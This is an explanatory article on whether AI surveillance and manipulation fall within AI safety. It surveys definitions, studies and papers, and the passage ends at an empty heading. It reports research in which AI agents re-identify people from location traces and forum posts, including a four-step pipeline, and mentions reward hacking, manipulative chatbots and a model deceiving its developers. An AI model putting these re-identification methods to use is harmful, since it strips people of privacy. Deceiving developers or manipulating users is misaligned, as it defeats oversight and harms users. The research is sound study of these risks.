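# Whether AI-Enabled Surveillance and Human Manipulation Fall Within the Scope of AI Safety

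## What AI safety covers and how this dispute arose

AI safety is the field of research and policy that works to prevent harm from AI systems. Almost everyone who uses the term would include the danger of a powerful system escaping human control. People disagree more about topics further from this danger, including surveillance and the manipulation of human beliefs. Some researchers want the field to cover both. Others think it should cover only catastrophes and leave privacy and human judgement to privacy law, AI ethics and ordinary politics.

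Suppose a government connects its street cameras to face-recognition software and uses the network to follow dissidents from one meeting to the next. The software does what the government wants. Now suppose a chatbot keeps agreeing with a person who talks to it for hours a day, until the person believes in a conspiracy that does not exist. The developer did not intend this. A definition of AI safety based on harm includes both cases, but one based on rogue machines or very large disasters excludes them, because neither case requires an AI system to disobey anyone or cause mass death.

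In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. They favour a broad definition, the Safety Conception, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Many safety researchers and organisations, they say, tend instead to describe the field's goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue that the choice of definition matters because a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, who works with whom, and which researchers governments treat as experts.

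### Basic terms

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the lasting loss of political freedom. An existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The difference matters for surveillance because a dictatorship that lasted a century and then fell would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one.

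Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. A camera network that tracks dissidents as its owner intends is well aligned, and better alignment would only make things worse for the dissidents.

AI-enabled surveillance is the use of AI to collect, link or interpret data about people in order to identify, monitor or predict them. It threatens privacy, which people often confuse with data security. Data security means keeping out people who have no permission to see the data, while privacy also depends on what the permitted holders can learn about a person and what they do with it. A police force could therefore keep its camera footage perfectly secure and still deprive everyone in a city of privacy. Help Net Security's *Most AI privacy research looks the wrong way* gives another example that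 involves no data breach, in which a model can infer someone's location or background from a picture or a short exchange of text. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, a 2023 forum post, makes the same distinction about Google. It expresses fairly little concern that hackers would break into Google's servers, and a great deal that Google had a central database of personal data.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement rather than by giving them good reasons. A chatbot that talks a user out of a false belief by laying out the evidence has persuaded without manipulating. If it gets the same result with an invented statistic, it has manipulated the user, even though the user ends up believing something true. Because manipulation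 is defined by how the influence works, a chatbot can manipulate someone without anybody having planned it. By these definitions, an experiment in which AI-written text changes people's minds measures persuasion, and researchers have to examine how the text changed their minds to identify manipulation.

### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, people writing about AI risks usually sorted them into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. In misuse, a person does something unethical with a working system, such as making a fake video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted both categories but thought they covered only the last step in the chain of causes leading to harm. Earlier in that chain, a technology can change people's circumstances and incentives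 so that harm becomes more likely whoever is in charge. They called the study of these earlier causes the structural perspective.

They gave the example of the European railway system before the First World War. The trains worked and nobody had misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still debate, this helped to cause the war and widen it.

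Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested distinguishing the perspectives by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have greatly reduced the risk, "accident" or "misuse" describes the case well. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. They named the erosion of privacy as a possible structural harm. Where AI makes data easier to collect, distribute and sell, privacy can shrink without a malfunction or an obvious wrongdoer.

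The camera network is misuse if one thinks it is wrong to track dissidents. Its owner would call it public order, so the label depends on a political judgement that can't be made by inspecting the software. The problem is also structural, because once watching a whole city becomes cheap, rulers who could never have paid thousands of informers can afford it. Replacing one official with a kinder one does not change that cost.

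The chatbot case is harder to classify. The harm is an accident if the developer wanted a helpful assistant and got one that feeds delusions, and misuse if somebody instructed it to spread falsehoods. If companies train their chatbots to keep people talking because they would otherwise lose customers to competitors, the cause is at least partly structural. Negligence complicates the classification further, since a developer may know that long conversations sometimes go wrong and release the product anyway. A commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* put negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah added that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing.

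These labels can also apply to the same event. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers, under pressure to impress a new chief executive, had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. A chatbot's harmful behavior could easily have similar causes, in which case a technical fix would address only some of them.

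### The line drawn in 2016

A field that studied only accidents would notice the chatbot and miss the camera network. That is roughly the line that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, drew for an early and influential technical agenda. They restricted themselves to accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design, and they explained five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

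- *Side effects:* the robot knocks over a vase because that way is quicker.
- *Reward hacking:* it earns its reward for a tidy office by covering messes so that it cannot see them.
- *Scalable oversight:* it has to tell a lost phone from a sweet wrapper, but cannot keep asking people what belongs to whom.
- *Safe exploration:* it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
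- *Distributional shift:* it applies habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

In each of these, the machine fails to do what its designer intended. Near the end of their paper, Amodei and colleagues listed six further themes that they would not pursue: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The camera network belongs under "abuse", which covered the misuse of machine learning to attack or harm people. Their "privacy" theme was narrower than surveillance and concerned protecting sensitive sources, such as medical data, when people apply machine learning to them.

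This list appeared under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", and Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported such work and thought it urgent, so including privacy in the list did not place it outside AI safety. But they also observed that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean accident risk, and their own paper set out a research programme for AI safety in that sense.

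*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 agenda with a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, who used "safety" more broadly. They included monitoring AI systems and protecting the larger setting in which a system operates, for instance from cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

### From two communities to a proposal in 2026

Privacy did not move toward the core of AI safety in the same way, partly because the AI ethics community was already working on it. AI safety grew out of philosophical writing about superintelligent machines and human extinction, while AI ethics came from applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of technology. AI ethics researchers concentrated on fairness, accountability and harms that people were already suffering.

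*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the distance between the two fields using 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, drawn from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. That figure alone overstates the division, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had keywords from both fields in their work. The keywords are more useful for the present dispute than the percentage. Roytburg and Miller took them from surveys of each field, and placed "surveillance technology", "facial recognition", "data privacy" and "human autonomy" under ethics, and "strategic manipulation" under safety, beside AI deception. This is evidence of how researchers classify the topics, but not of whether they classify them well.

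People concerned with AI safety had nonetheless raised the question of surveillance some years earlier. In August 2017 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller posted *Ideological engineering and social control* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Miller (2017) asked whether government control of people's behaviour and ideas might become one of AI's biggest medium-term safety risks. He had in mind Chinese plans to monitor public spaces with sensors that recognise faces, voices and movements, and to monitor social media. Later systems might model a population's likely reactions and test propaganda on the model before anyone broadcast it.

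Miller thought that none of this required AI with anything like general human ability, and that the systems would not have to be very reliable, since their mistakes would stay hidden inside the security services. He granted that the result "probably isn't an existential risk", but thought it could make other catastrophes more likely wherever citizens' oversight would have reduced the danger from pandemics, nuclear weapons or more capable AI.

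The dispute reached the wider public in March 2023, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms the industry was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) described the exchange and warned against dividing people into two opposed camps, because many fit neither, and the supposed opponents support many of the same policies and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously.

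Governments took up the word "safety" in the same year, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The summit's declaration placed particular safety risks at the frontier of AI capability and mentioned privacy and human rights among AI's broader impacts. The summit also led to a series of scientific assessments, and the 2025 edition covered privacy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a narrower scope and leaves privacy, bias and copyright to other assessments. It still covers manipulation, as a form of malicious use, and threats to human autonomy, as a risk from the widespread use of AI.

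Two forum posts in 2023 accused the safety community of neglect. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* argued that personal data helps AI systems model people better, which makes people easier to deceive. *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* argued that AI and stored behavioural data already let powerful organisations steer what people are willing to think, though its writer had no access to the data that would test this. Both writers considered aligning very powerful AI the larger problem. One set aside government surveillance because it did not seem to be an existential risk, and the other insisted that manipulation must not take attention away from AI safety.

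The most direct argument that these problems belong in AI safety came on 25 May 2026 from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written the accident agenda with five others ten years earlier. *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposed that the field should work to protect people's ability to keep control of their beliefs and actions. Its examples included the many reports of people, including some with no earlier history of mental illness, who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots.

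### Three questions that run together

The people who answered Miller in 2017 disagreed with him, and also talked past one another. In the replies to *Ideological engineering and social control*, one person accepted that there was a problem but would not classify it as AI safety, and thought it better to treat the power of the big platforms as a general problem than as one about AI. Another explained the neglect by saying that the topic mattered less than the safety of human-level AI and was harder to do anything about, because strong interests would resist a solution. They were answering different questions:

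1. Does the topic belong to the field?
2. How much of the field's effort does it deserve?
3. Who is best placed to do the work?

Whether a problem belongs to AI safety depends on how the field is defined, but how much effort it deserves depends on how bad and how likely the harm is, and on what additional work would achieve. Someone could therefore consider surveillance clearly an AI safety problem and still put nearly all of the field's money into preventing loss of control. They could also place surveillance outside the field and still urge some safety researchers to spend a year on it.

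Who should do the work depends on skills, access and authority, and the answer may differ for the two cases. A legislature or a court can forbid a police force to track dissidents, which no machine-learning researcher can do. The company that runs a chatbot has the conversations and controls the training, so it can look for harmful patterns and change the system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers, arguing that scholars in those fields have long studied how bad outcomes arise when nobody wants them.

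## Three definitions of AI safety and where each draws the line

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the broad definition they favour with two narrower ones. Each definition specifies which research projects count as AI safety research.

- *The Safety Conception:* a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- *The Catastrophic Conception:* the field is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future AI systems.
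- *The Engineering Conception:* the field is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that tries to make engineered systems less dangerous, and a project belongs if it applies that discipline's methods to AI.

An engineer applying these methods to a chatbot would list the ways a conversation could injure a user (hazard identification), estimate how likely each one is (risk analysis) and propose changes that lower the total risk (risk management). The Engineering Conception has to define AI safety by these methods, because a definition based only on the aim of reducing harm would be the same as the Safety Conception.

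The Safety Conception is wide, but it doesn't cover everything. For example, it excludes research on how AI might allow new forms of political representation, because that work aims to bring about something good rather than prevent a harm.

### What people profess and what they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are using, and its operative concept, which they use in practice to sort cases. They think that many safety researchers would probably accept the Safety Conception if asked, but that some researchers and organisations use the Catastrophic Conception in practice. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, defined the field as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, and added that it was particularly concerned with existential risks.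 The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, gave the danger from powerful misaligned AI as its main reason for existing.

Most of this evidence is self-description, which shows how people talk about the field but only indirectly how they classify its work. Counts of papers are closer to a record of practice. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Its definition of safety was deliberately narrow, close to the one in AI companies' own safety rules, but still covered 2,182 papers. Of these, 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were about control of untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological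 risk. Only 11% of the abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, and 37% mentioned no harm of any kind. The study focused on racial harm, which came up in eight of the safety papers.

The 1.3% figure surely understates how much of the work is motivated by fear of catastrophe. A researcher may study a model's internals because they fear extinction but not say so in the abstract, and the count omits workshops, journals and preprints. Still, this evidence suggests that most of the field does technical work that could serve either the broad aim or the aim of preventing catastrophe, and that its papers often mention neither.

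### The case for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the three definitions using conceptual engineering, which means working out what a term should mean, given what people need it for, rather than what it currently means. They think a definition of AI safety should explain why the field's recognised research programmes belong together, and that using it should help to reduce the harm that AI causes.

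A philosopher who asks whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power seems to have little in common with an engineer who writes software to flag unusual inputs. The Safety Conception connects them because both are trying to prevent harm from AI. The paper argues that the Catastrophic Conception is worse at explaining what safety research has in common, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods are much the same whatever the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from. Several catastrophic risks are also larger versions of familiar ones. For example, the permanent loss of political power by most people would be an extreme case of the damage to democracy that researchers on social harms already study.

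Under the Catastrophic Conception, an experiment on a present-day model counts as AI safety only with the added premise that its lessons will carry over to more powerful systems. Two teams could then do the same work, and only the one that wrote about future systems would qualify. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, but the same complaint applies to their own definition, which also depends on a project's aim. If two teams ran the same experiment, one to prevent harm and one out of curiosity, only the first would be doing AI safety. Research also often rests on a premise about transfer. People who test cancer drugs on mice assume that they will learn something about humans, and nobody thinks this makes the boundaries of cancer research arbitrary. The point about continuity is stronger, because a field that studied only the largest version of a problem would miss lessons from the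 smaller ones.

The practical argument is a comparison of three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much AI harm they can be expected to prevent. The second counts only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Governments consult experts on the same basis in each case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would probably reduce harm the most, because the other two automatically pass over some work that would reduce it. They add that a company could use talk of future catastrophe to look responsible while resisting rules on the products it sells today.

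Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that catastrophic risk would then lose only its automatic priority. If preventing catastrophe is the best way to reduce harm, people who rank problems on their merits will still put it first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it isn't the best way.

### Whether a broad field would choose well

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's conclusion follows almost directly from how they describe the three communities. The projects that would reduce harm from AI include all those that deal with catastrophe, so the best project overall prevents at least as much harm as the best catastrophe project. A community that can always identify the best project therefore loses nothing by considering the wider set. They stipulate that the broad community has this ability, which real fields lack.

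Funders and reviewers have to guess which projects are more valuable, and this gets harder as the projects become less alike. They might have to choose between a test that catches models lying to their developers and a study of how to limit police use of face recognition. The test's value depends on how future systems will behave, while the study's depends on courts and elections. Few people can judge both, and where nobody can, reputation, fashion and ease of measurement probably have a large influence on the choice.

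Silva and Oduro found that about 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, while around 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in real use. These figures describe a field under a narrow definition, so they are not evidence against a broader one in particular. But they suggest that a new definition would not by itself change what researchers choose to study. A project on surveillance needs evidence from police forces and the people they watch, which these researchers seldom gather.

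A specialised field might also reduce more harm than a general one, because people get better at what they do all day. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) makes a similar argument for a different boundary. It proposes keeping "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for defence against deliberate attacks on a system. Its example is a message that may change on its way to the recipient. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption. But an intelligent attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so protecting against one requires a code that depends on a secret key. The two threats call for different tools, and so for people with different training.

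Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, also see some value in even imperfect boundaries between AI safety and neighbouring fields. Boundaries help settle who must prevent a harm and who answers for it afterwards. They also make it harder to pass off gains in other properties, such as general ability, as gains in safety.

All this assumes that other researchers do the work that safety specialists leave alone, which is doubtful for surveillance. Silva and Oduro's scheme puts surveillance under AI ethics, and of the 4,226 ethics papers they found, 27 were mainly about surveillance and policing. (Privacy, which includes technical methods for protecting training data, had 949.) The true total is larger, because legal scholars and social scientists mostly publish elsewhere. Still, 27 papers in six years is very few for a topic that safety researchers are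 supposed to be able to leave to other fields.

It also assumes that findings travel between the fields. Roytburg and Miller found that chains of up to five co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. When they kept the same network but shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%. They also stress that few people connect the communities, since 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between them. That looks less alarming given that the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, because most research networks depend heavily on a few well-connected people. Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whom.

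A broad definition of AI safety is compatible with specialised teams, just as a hospital can have one general aim and many departments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, but this does not follow from their definition. Someone could accept that surveillance research is AI safety research and still want a separate team of specialists to do it.

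### Surveillance that injures nobody directly

Harding and Kirk-Giannini name privacy and surveillance among the social harms that AI safety should cover. But in response to the objection that their definition includes everything, they say that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm. Surveillance raises questions about harm as well as about power and legitimacy, so it is unclear how much of it their definition includes.

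The city-wide camera network might never misidentify anyone, and the police might follow the law and never use it to arrest anyone. A researcher looking for harm would then find little to measure. But the government would still know who went to which meeting, and residents could not inspect the records or stop a later government from using them. They would object to someone holding this power over them without their agreement.

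According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, AI safety research generally assumes that some outcome is harmful and measurable, and asks how to prevent it. Research that disputes those assumptions often falls outside the field. By this standard, a project to reduce false matches in a face recognition network counts as AI safety because false matches lead to wrongful arrests, even though it also makes the network better at tracking dissidents. A project that asks whether the police should have the network at all might not count.

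One solution is to treat the loss of privacy, or exposure to a power that one cannot challenge, as a harm in itself. The second project then qualifies, but this depends on a theory of harm, which the Safety Conception does not provide. Another is to treat later abuse as a risk, with a probability and a severity. This covers much of what people fear from surveillance, including abuse by a government that comes to power ten years from now, but not the objection that a government has no right to such records even if it never abuses them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow work to belong to more than one field, which is probably the right answer here. The risk of abuse belongs to AI safety, while whether a government has a right to the records is at least partly a question for political philosophy and law.

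### An older meaning of safety

Defenders of a narrow field could say that safety already had a settled meaning and that the broad camp has stretched it. Fearnley and Habli use the idea of concept creep to examine how the meaning has changed. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the idea in 2016 to describe how concepts related to harm expand over time. For example, "bullying" once meant children repeatedly and deliberately picking on weaker children. Its meaning spread horizontally to new kinds of cases, such as adults at work and messages online, and vertically to milder cases, such as unintended, one-off acts.

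Fearnley and Habli use as their baseline the usual definition in safety science, the study of how to keep aircraft, power stations and other engineered systems from hurting people. Under this definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and what counts as acceptable varies by industry. "Health" mainly means physical health, but it includes severe psychological injury such as trauma. They chose this definition because much AI safety work already uses methods from safety science, industrial standards rely on the definition, and people in the discipline broadly agree on what it means.

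Compared with it, "safety" in AI has expanded in both directions. The vertical change lowers the threshold for harm to health, from trauma and injury down to low mood, emotional dependence and compulsive use. Much of the concern about manipulative chatbots and social media feeds is about these less severe harms. The horizontal change adds existential risk and systemic injustice, which includes biased decisions and the erosion of democracy.

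By this baseline, someone who confines AI safety to human extinction has also moved away from the older meaning, and so cannot defend that definition by appealing to tradition. Fearnley and Habli's reason is that existential risk includes concerns about human agency and humanity's capacity to create value, as well as physical harm. That reason is open to question, because an AI system that killed everyone would obviously endanger human health. But safety science gives no support for counting only the largest harms, since an engineer who works on factory machinery also cares about preventing a single crushed hand.

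Some writers in the narrow camp also use a standard of acceptable risk far looser than the rules for a power station. The 2022 forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* calls an artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what humans can) safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. That threshold reflects how hard the writer thinks alignment is, and it defines a safe system rather than the field of AI safety.

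According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the narrow camp's definition, the Catastrophic Conception, is as old as the phrase "AI safety". That history is short, however, and people keep changing how they use the field's labels. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* reports a conversation with a researcher who claimed to do "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

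Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the expansion, though they do not say whether it has been good or bad overall. First, it gives people who assess a system's risks reason to look at the whole setting in which it operates, including how one harm contributes to another. Second, developers who write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, have to state which harms they considered and for whom they judged the remaining risk acceptable. The main drawback they describe is conflict within the field, partly over the fear that a word covering nearly every value will become meaningless.

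Even in established engineering, people disagree about whose safety counts. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) compare AI with cars in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, their report on a meeting of AI researchers and practitioners in San Francisco. A safety standard for cars may protect the driver, or also small children in the back, or also pedestrians, and some people would add those who breathe the exhaust. They think discussions of AI safety focus too much on a system's users and neglect the people its decisions affect, so they want policing on the agenda. Someone walking past a police camera is like the pedestrian, because they neither bought the system nor chose to use it.

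### What a review of the literature found

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested the narrow picture against published research. They worried that presenting AI safety as a project about existential risk would exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public and lead people who doubt the predictions to resist safety measures. They searched two databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, for work on AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in its title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers in the search, which ended on 1 November 2023, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or dealt with one very particular application.

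They sorted these by the type of risk. From most to least frequent, the eight types were:

1. noise and outliers in the data;
2. lack of monitoring;
3. misspecified systems, where developers misunderstood what the system was for or what it needed;
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes agents whose goals do not match human preferences;
5. unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error;
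6. adversarial attacks;
7. conditions that change after training;
8. undesirable behaviour, the group that includes the few papers directly about existential risk.

The review shows that much AI safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but its method exaggerates the share of such work. A search for "robust" will return many papers on noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out the online forums where much of the writing on existential risk appears.

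The review offers less support for including surveillance in the field. Privacy appears twice, both times in a minor role: poor monitoring may fail to protect it, and developers who mishandle data can sometimes remove that data's influence from a trained model. The review documents a wide range of technical failures, but none of its eight types covers an owner using a properly working system against people. Its rule against very particular applications could also have excluded a study of police face recognition, if the search had found one.

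### Four cases

The table applies five definitions to research on four problems. The first three rows are Harding and Kirk-Giannini's conceptions, the fourth is Fearnley and Habli's baseline, and the fifth is Lin and colleagues' distinction based on intent. None of these writers classified all four problems, so the entries show what their wording implies. In the first problem, police identify everyone at a protest. In the second, a companion chatbot uses a lonely user's guilt to keep the conversation going. In the third, a broker lawfully sells location records to a firm that uses AI to profile the people in them. In the fourth, a model hides what it is doing from the company that built it.

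| Definition | State face recognition | Manipulative companion chatbot | Sale of personal data | AI that deceives its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | In, if the work aims to prevent harm such as persecution; unclear if it asks what right the state has to watch | In | In, so far as the AI profiling causes the harm; the sale alone is not enough | In |
| Catastrophic Conception | Out, unless the work concerns a lasting loss of political freedom | Out, unless the work concerns influence on a catastrophic scale | Out | In, and close to the centre |
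| Engineering Conception | In for analysing errors and hazards; out for legal or political work | In for testing and redesign | Mostly out, since the main remedy is a rule about trade | In for tests and monitoring; out for theory about why an agent might deceive |
| Safety-science baseline | In only where it leads to injury or damage | In for severe psychological injury; out for low mood or lost evenings | Out, unless a buyer uses the data to injure someone | In where the deception hides a danger to health, property or the environment |
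| Unintended harm only | Out, except for errors | In if the manipulation is a side effect of training; doubtful if the company designed it | Out | In, if nobody intended the deception |

An AI that deceives its developers is a safety problem under all three definitions, which may be why people who disagree about how to define the field can work on deception together. Selling personal data barely qualifies under any of them, because even the broadest definition covers only harm from AI systems, and brokers traded in records long before anyone could analyse them with a language model.

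Whether the chatbot's manipulation is a safety problem can depend on the company's motives. If training produced it by accident, it is a safety problem in the fifth row. If the company wanted it, the harm is intended, so it isn't a safety problem, and it isn't a security problem either, because nobody attacked the system. The harm from police face recognition is also left out, because the police own the network and use it as its makers intended. Lin and colleagues' two fields would cover how to make the cameras accurate and how to keep hackers out, but not how the cameras affect the people at the protest.

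Safety standards usually extend beyond what a designer intends. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that the international guideline ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls for designers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse. On that principle, a company that sold face recognition to a government known for jailing its critics would have to treat the arrests that followed as its own concern.

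## How AI turns recorded data into knowledge about a person

A street camera records a face passing a corner at 6.40 in the evening. To learn that the face belongs to a nurse who is organising a strike, somebody has to collect more records, link them to one identity, infer things she never disclosed, and pick her out of millions of other people. Computers helped with all these steps before language models existed, and AI changes some of them much more than others.

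### Collection

Data collection has changed the least. Phones report their position to apps, shops keep purchase histories, people post their opinions, and US police departments track licence plates with cameras from the company Flock. Data brokers, which package and sell such records, already hold enormous amounts of them. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) mentions a single broker's file with more than 50 billion location points from 12 million American phones, covering only a few months.

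AI makes it possible to use records that nobody has organised. With older systems, analysts had to sort material into categories such as names and telephone numbers before a computer could compare it. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a language model can extract facts directly from unsorted reports, transcripts and posts. An interviewee in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) described the same change, saying that agencies used to be limited by how much they could collect and are now limited by how much they can analyse.

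### Linking records to a name

Brokers usually sell location data without names and call it anonymous. But people's movements differ so much that knowing where someone was at four times was enough to single out 95% of the people in one dataset of 1.5 million phone users. Gender, birth date and ZIP code together single out most Americans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on Executive Branch Agency Handling of CAI containing PII* cites an estimate of 63%, and the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had earlier estimated 87%.

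A unique record has no name on it, and finding the name used to take a skilled investigator hours. Thees and colleagues tested whether AI agents, language models that can use tools such as web search on their own, could do this work. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and generated three weeks of simulated phone locations around each person's real home and workplace, adding gaps and made-up leisure stops. The agents worked out where the phone was at night and during working hours, and turned those places into addresses. They checked an official register to see how many households lived in the building, then searched directories, employers' websites and social media for someone who matched both addresses.

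The agents named 19 of the 43 volunteers and got 18 right, a success rate of 42%. On average, each target took 17 minutes and cost $2.24. The researchers checked manually and found that only 25 of the 43 could be identified from public sources. For comparison, a 2007 study that looked up drivers' home locations in a telephone directory named about 5% of 172 people. The 42% rate may not hold elsewhere, since about half of the volunteers lived in single-household buildings and 19 appeared in a public residential register. Real traces can also be messier than artificial ones.

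Writing can identify people too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and usernames from the profiles and gave an agent a summary of the rest. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 each.

Their larger experiment went the other way, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. It had four steps:

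1. *Extract:* a language model summarises what each user's posts reveal, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. *Search:* software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and picks the 100 closest candidates.
3. *Reason:* one model chooses the best candidate or declines to choose, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. *Calibrate:* the attacker keeps only the matches above a chosen level of confidence.

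When the threshold was set so that 99% of the matches it kept were correct, this method identified 45.1% of the people, compared with 4.4% without the reasoning step. An older technique, adapted from an attack that matched Netflix ratings to public film reviews, identified 0.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model compare candidates much as a human investigator would.

Everyone in these tests had openly linked the two accounts, and people with something to hide probably write more carefully. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate the share of people they found. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar for other users. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can check guesses about people who have stayed anonymous.

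*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) dealt with the marking problem by generating 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Of the 15 model configurations tested, the best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, named 15% to 28% of the people without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

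The figure for real interviews was far lower. Wen and Li verified matches for 43, or 3.4%, of 1,250 anonymised interviews about work that the AI company Anthropic had published. They had no list of true identities, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Still, 3.4% is probably a better guide than 48% to the risk for an ordinary person who gives an interview, because the artificial interviews all concerned people whose public presence a search could find.

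Someone who never gives an interview may still leave a record of chatbot prompts. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI company could match prompts to earlier conversations by known customers when another service passed the prompts on without the user's name. The company could do so at least once for about 50% to 75% of the known users in a set of programming conversations, though this result rests on only about 30 people. In a set of general conversations, it could do so for at most about 10%. In both sets, the attack also wrongly matched up to 10% of the users who were not known customers, which is far too many for an attacker who needs to be sure.

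### Whether people can hide

The usual defence is software that masks names, places and organisations. Wen and Li tested it on 143 interviews that at least one model configuration had solved. After masking, 85.3% of them were still solved by at least one configuration. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned with a project and a range of years. Replacing identifying details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, though several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

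Telling the model not to identify anyone brought the average down to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its searches. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that models can also identify people without being asked, during apparently harmless data analysis.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents a stronger defence. A model with web search first finds details that could identify a person, and the system then masks them and writes vaguer replacements. The researchers tested it on 53 real interviews whose subjects AI agents had identified. Between 0 and 7 remained identifiable, depending on the attacking model, compared with 26 to 40 after ordinary name masking. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers set out to preserve.

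This helps an organisation about to publish interviews, but it does much less for someone whose forum posts have been public for ten years, because other people already have copies. It also offers no mathematical guarantee, so a better attacker could undo some of the protection later.

### Inferring what nobody disclosed

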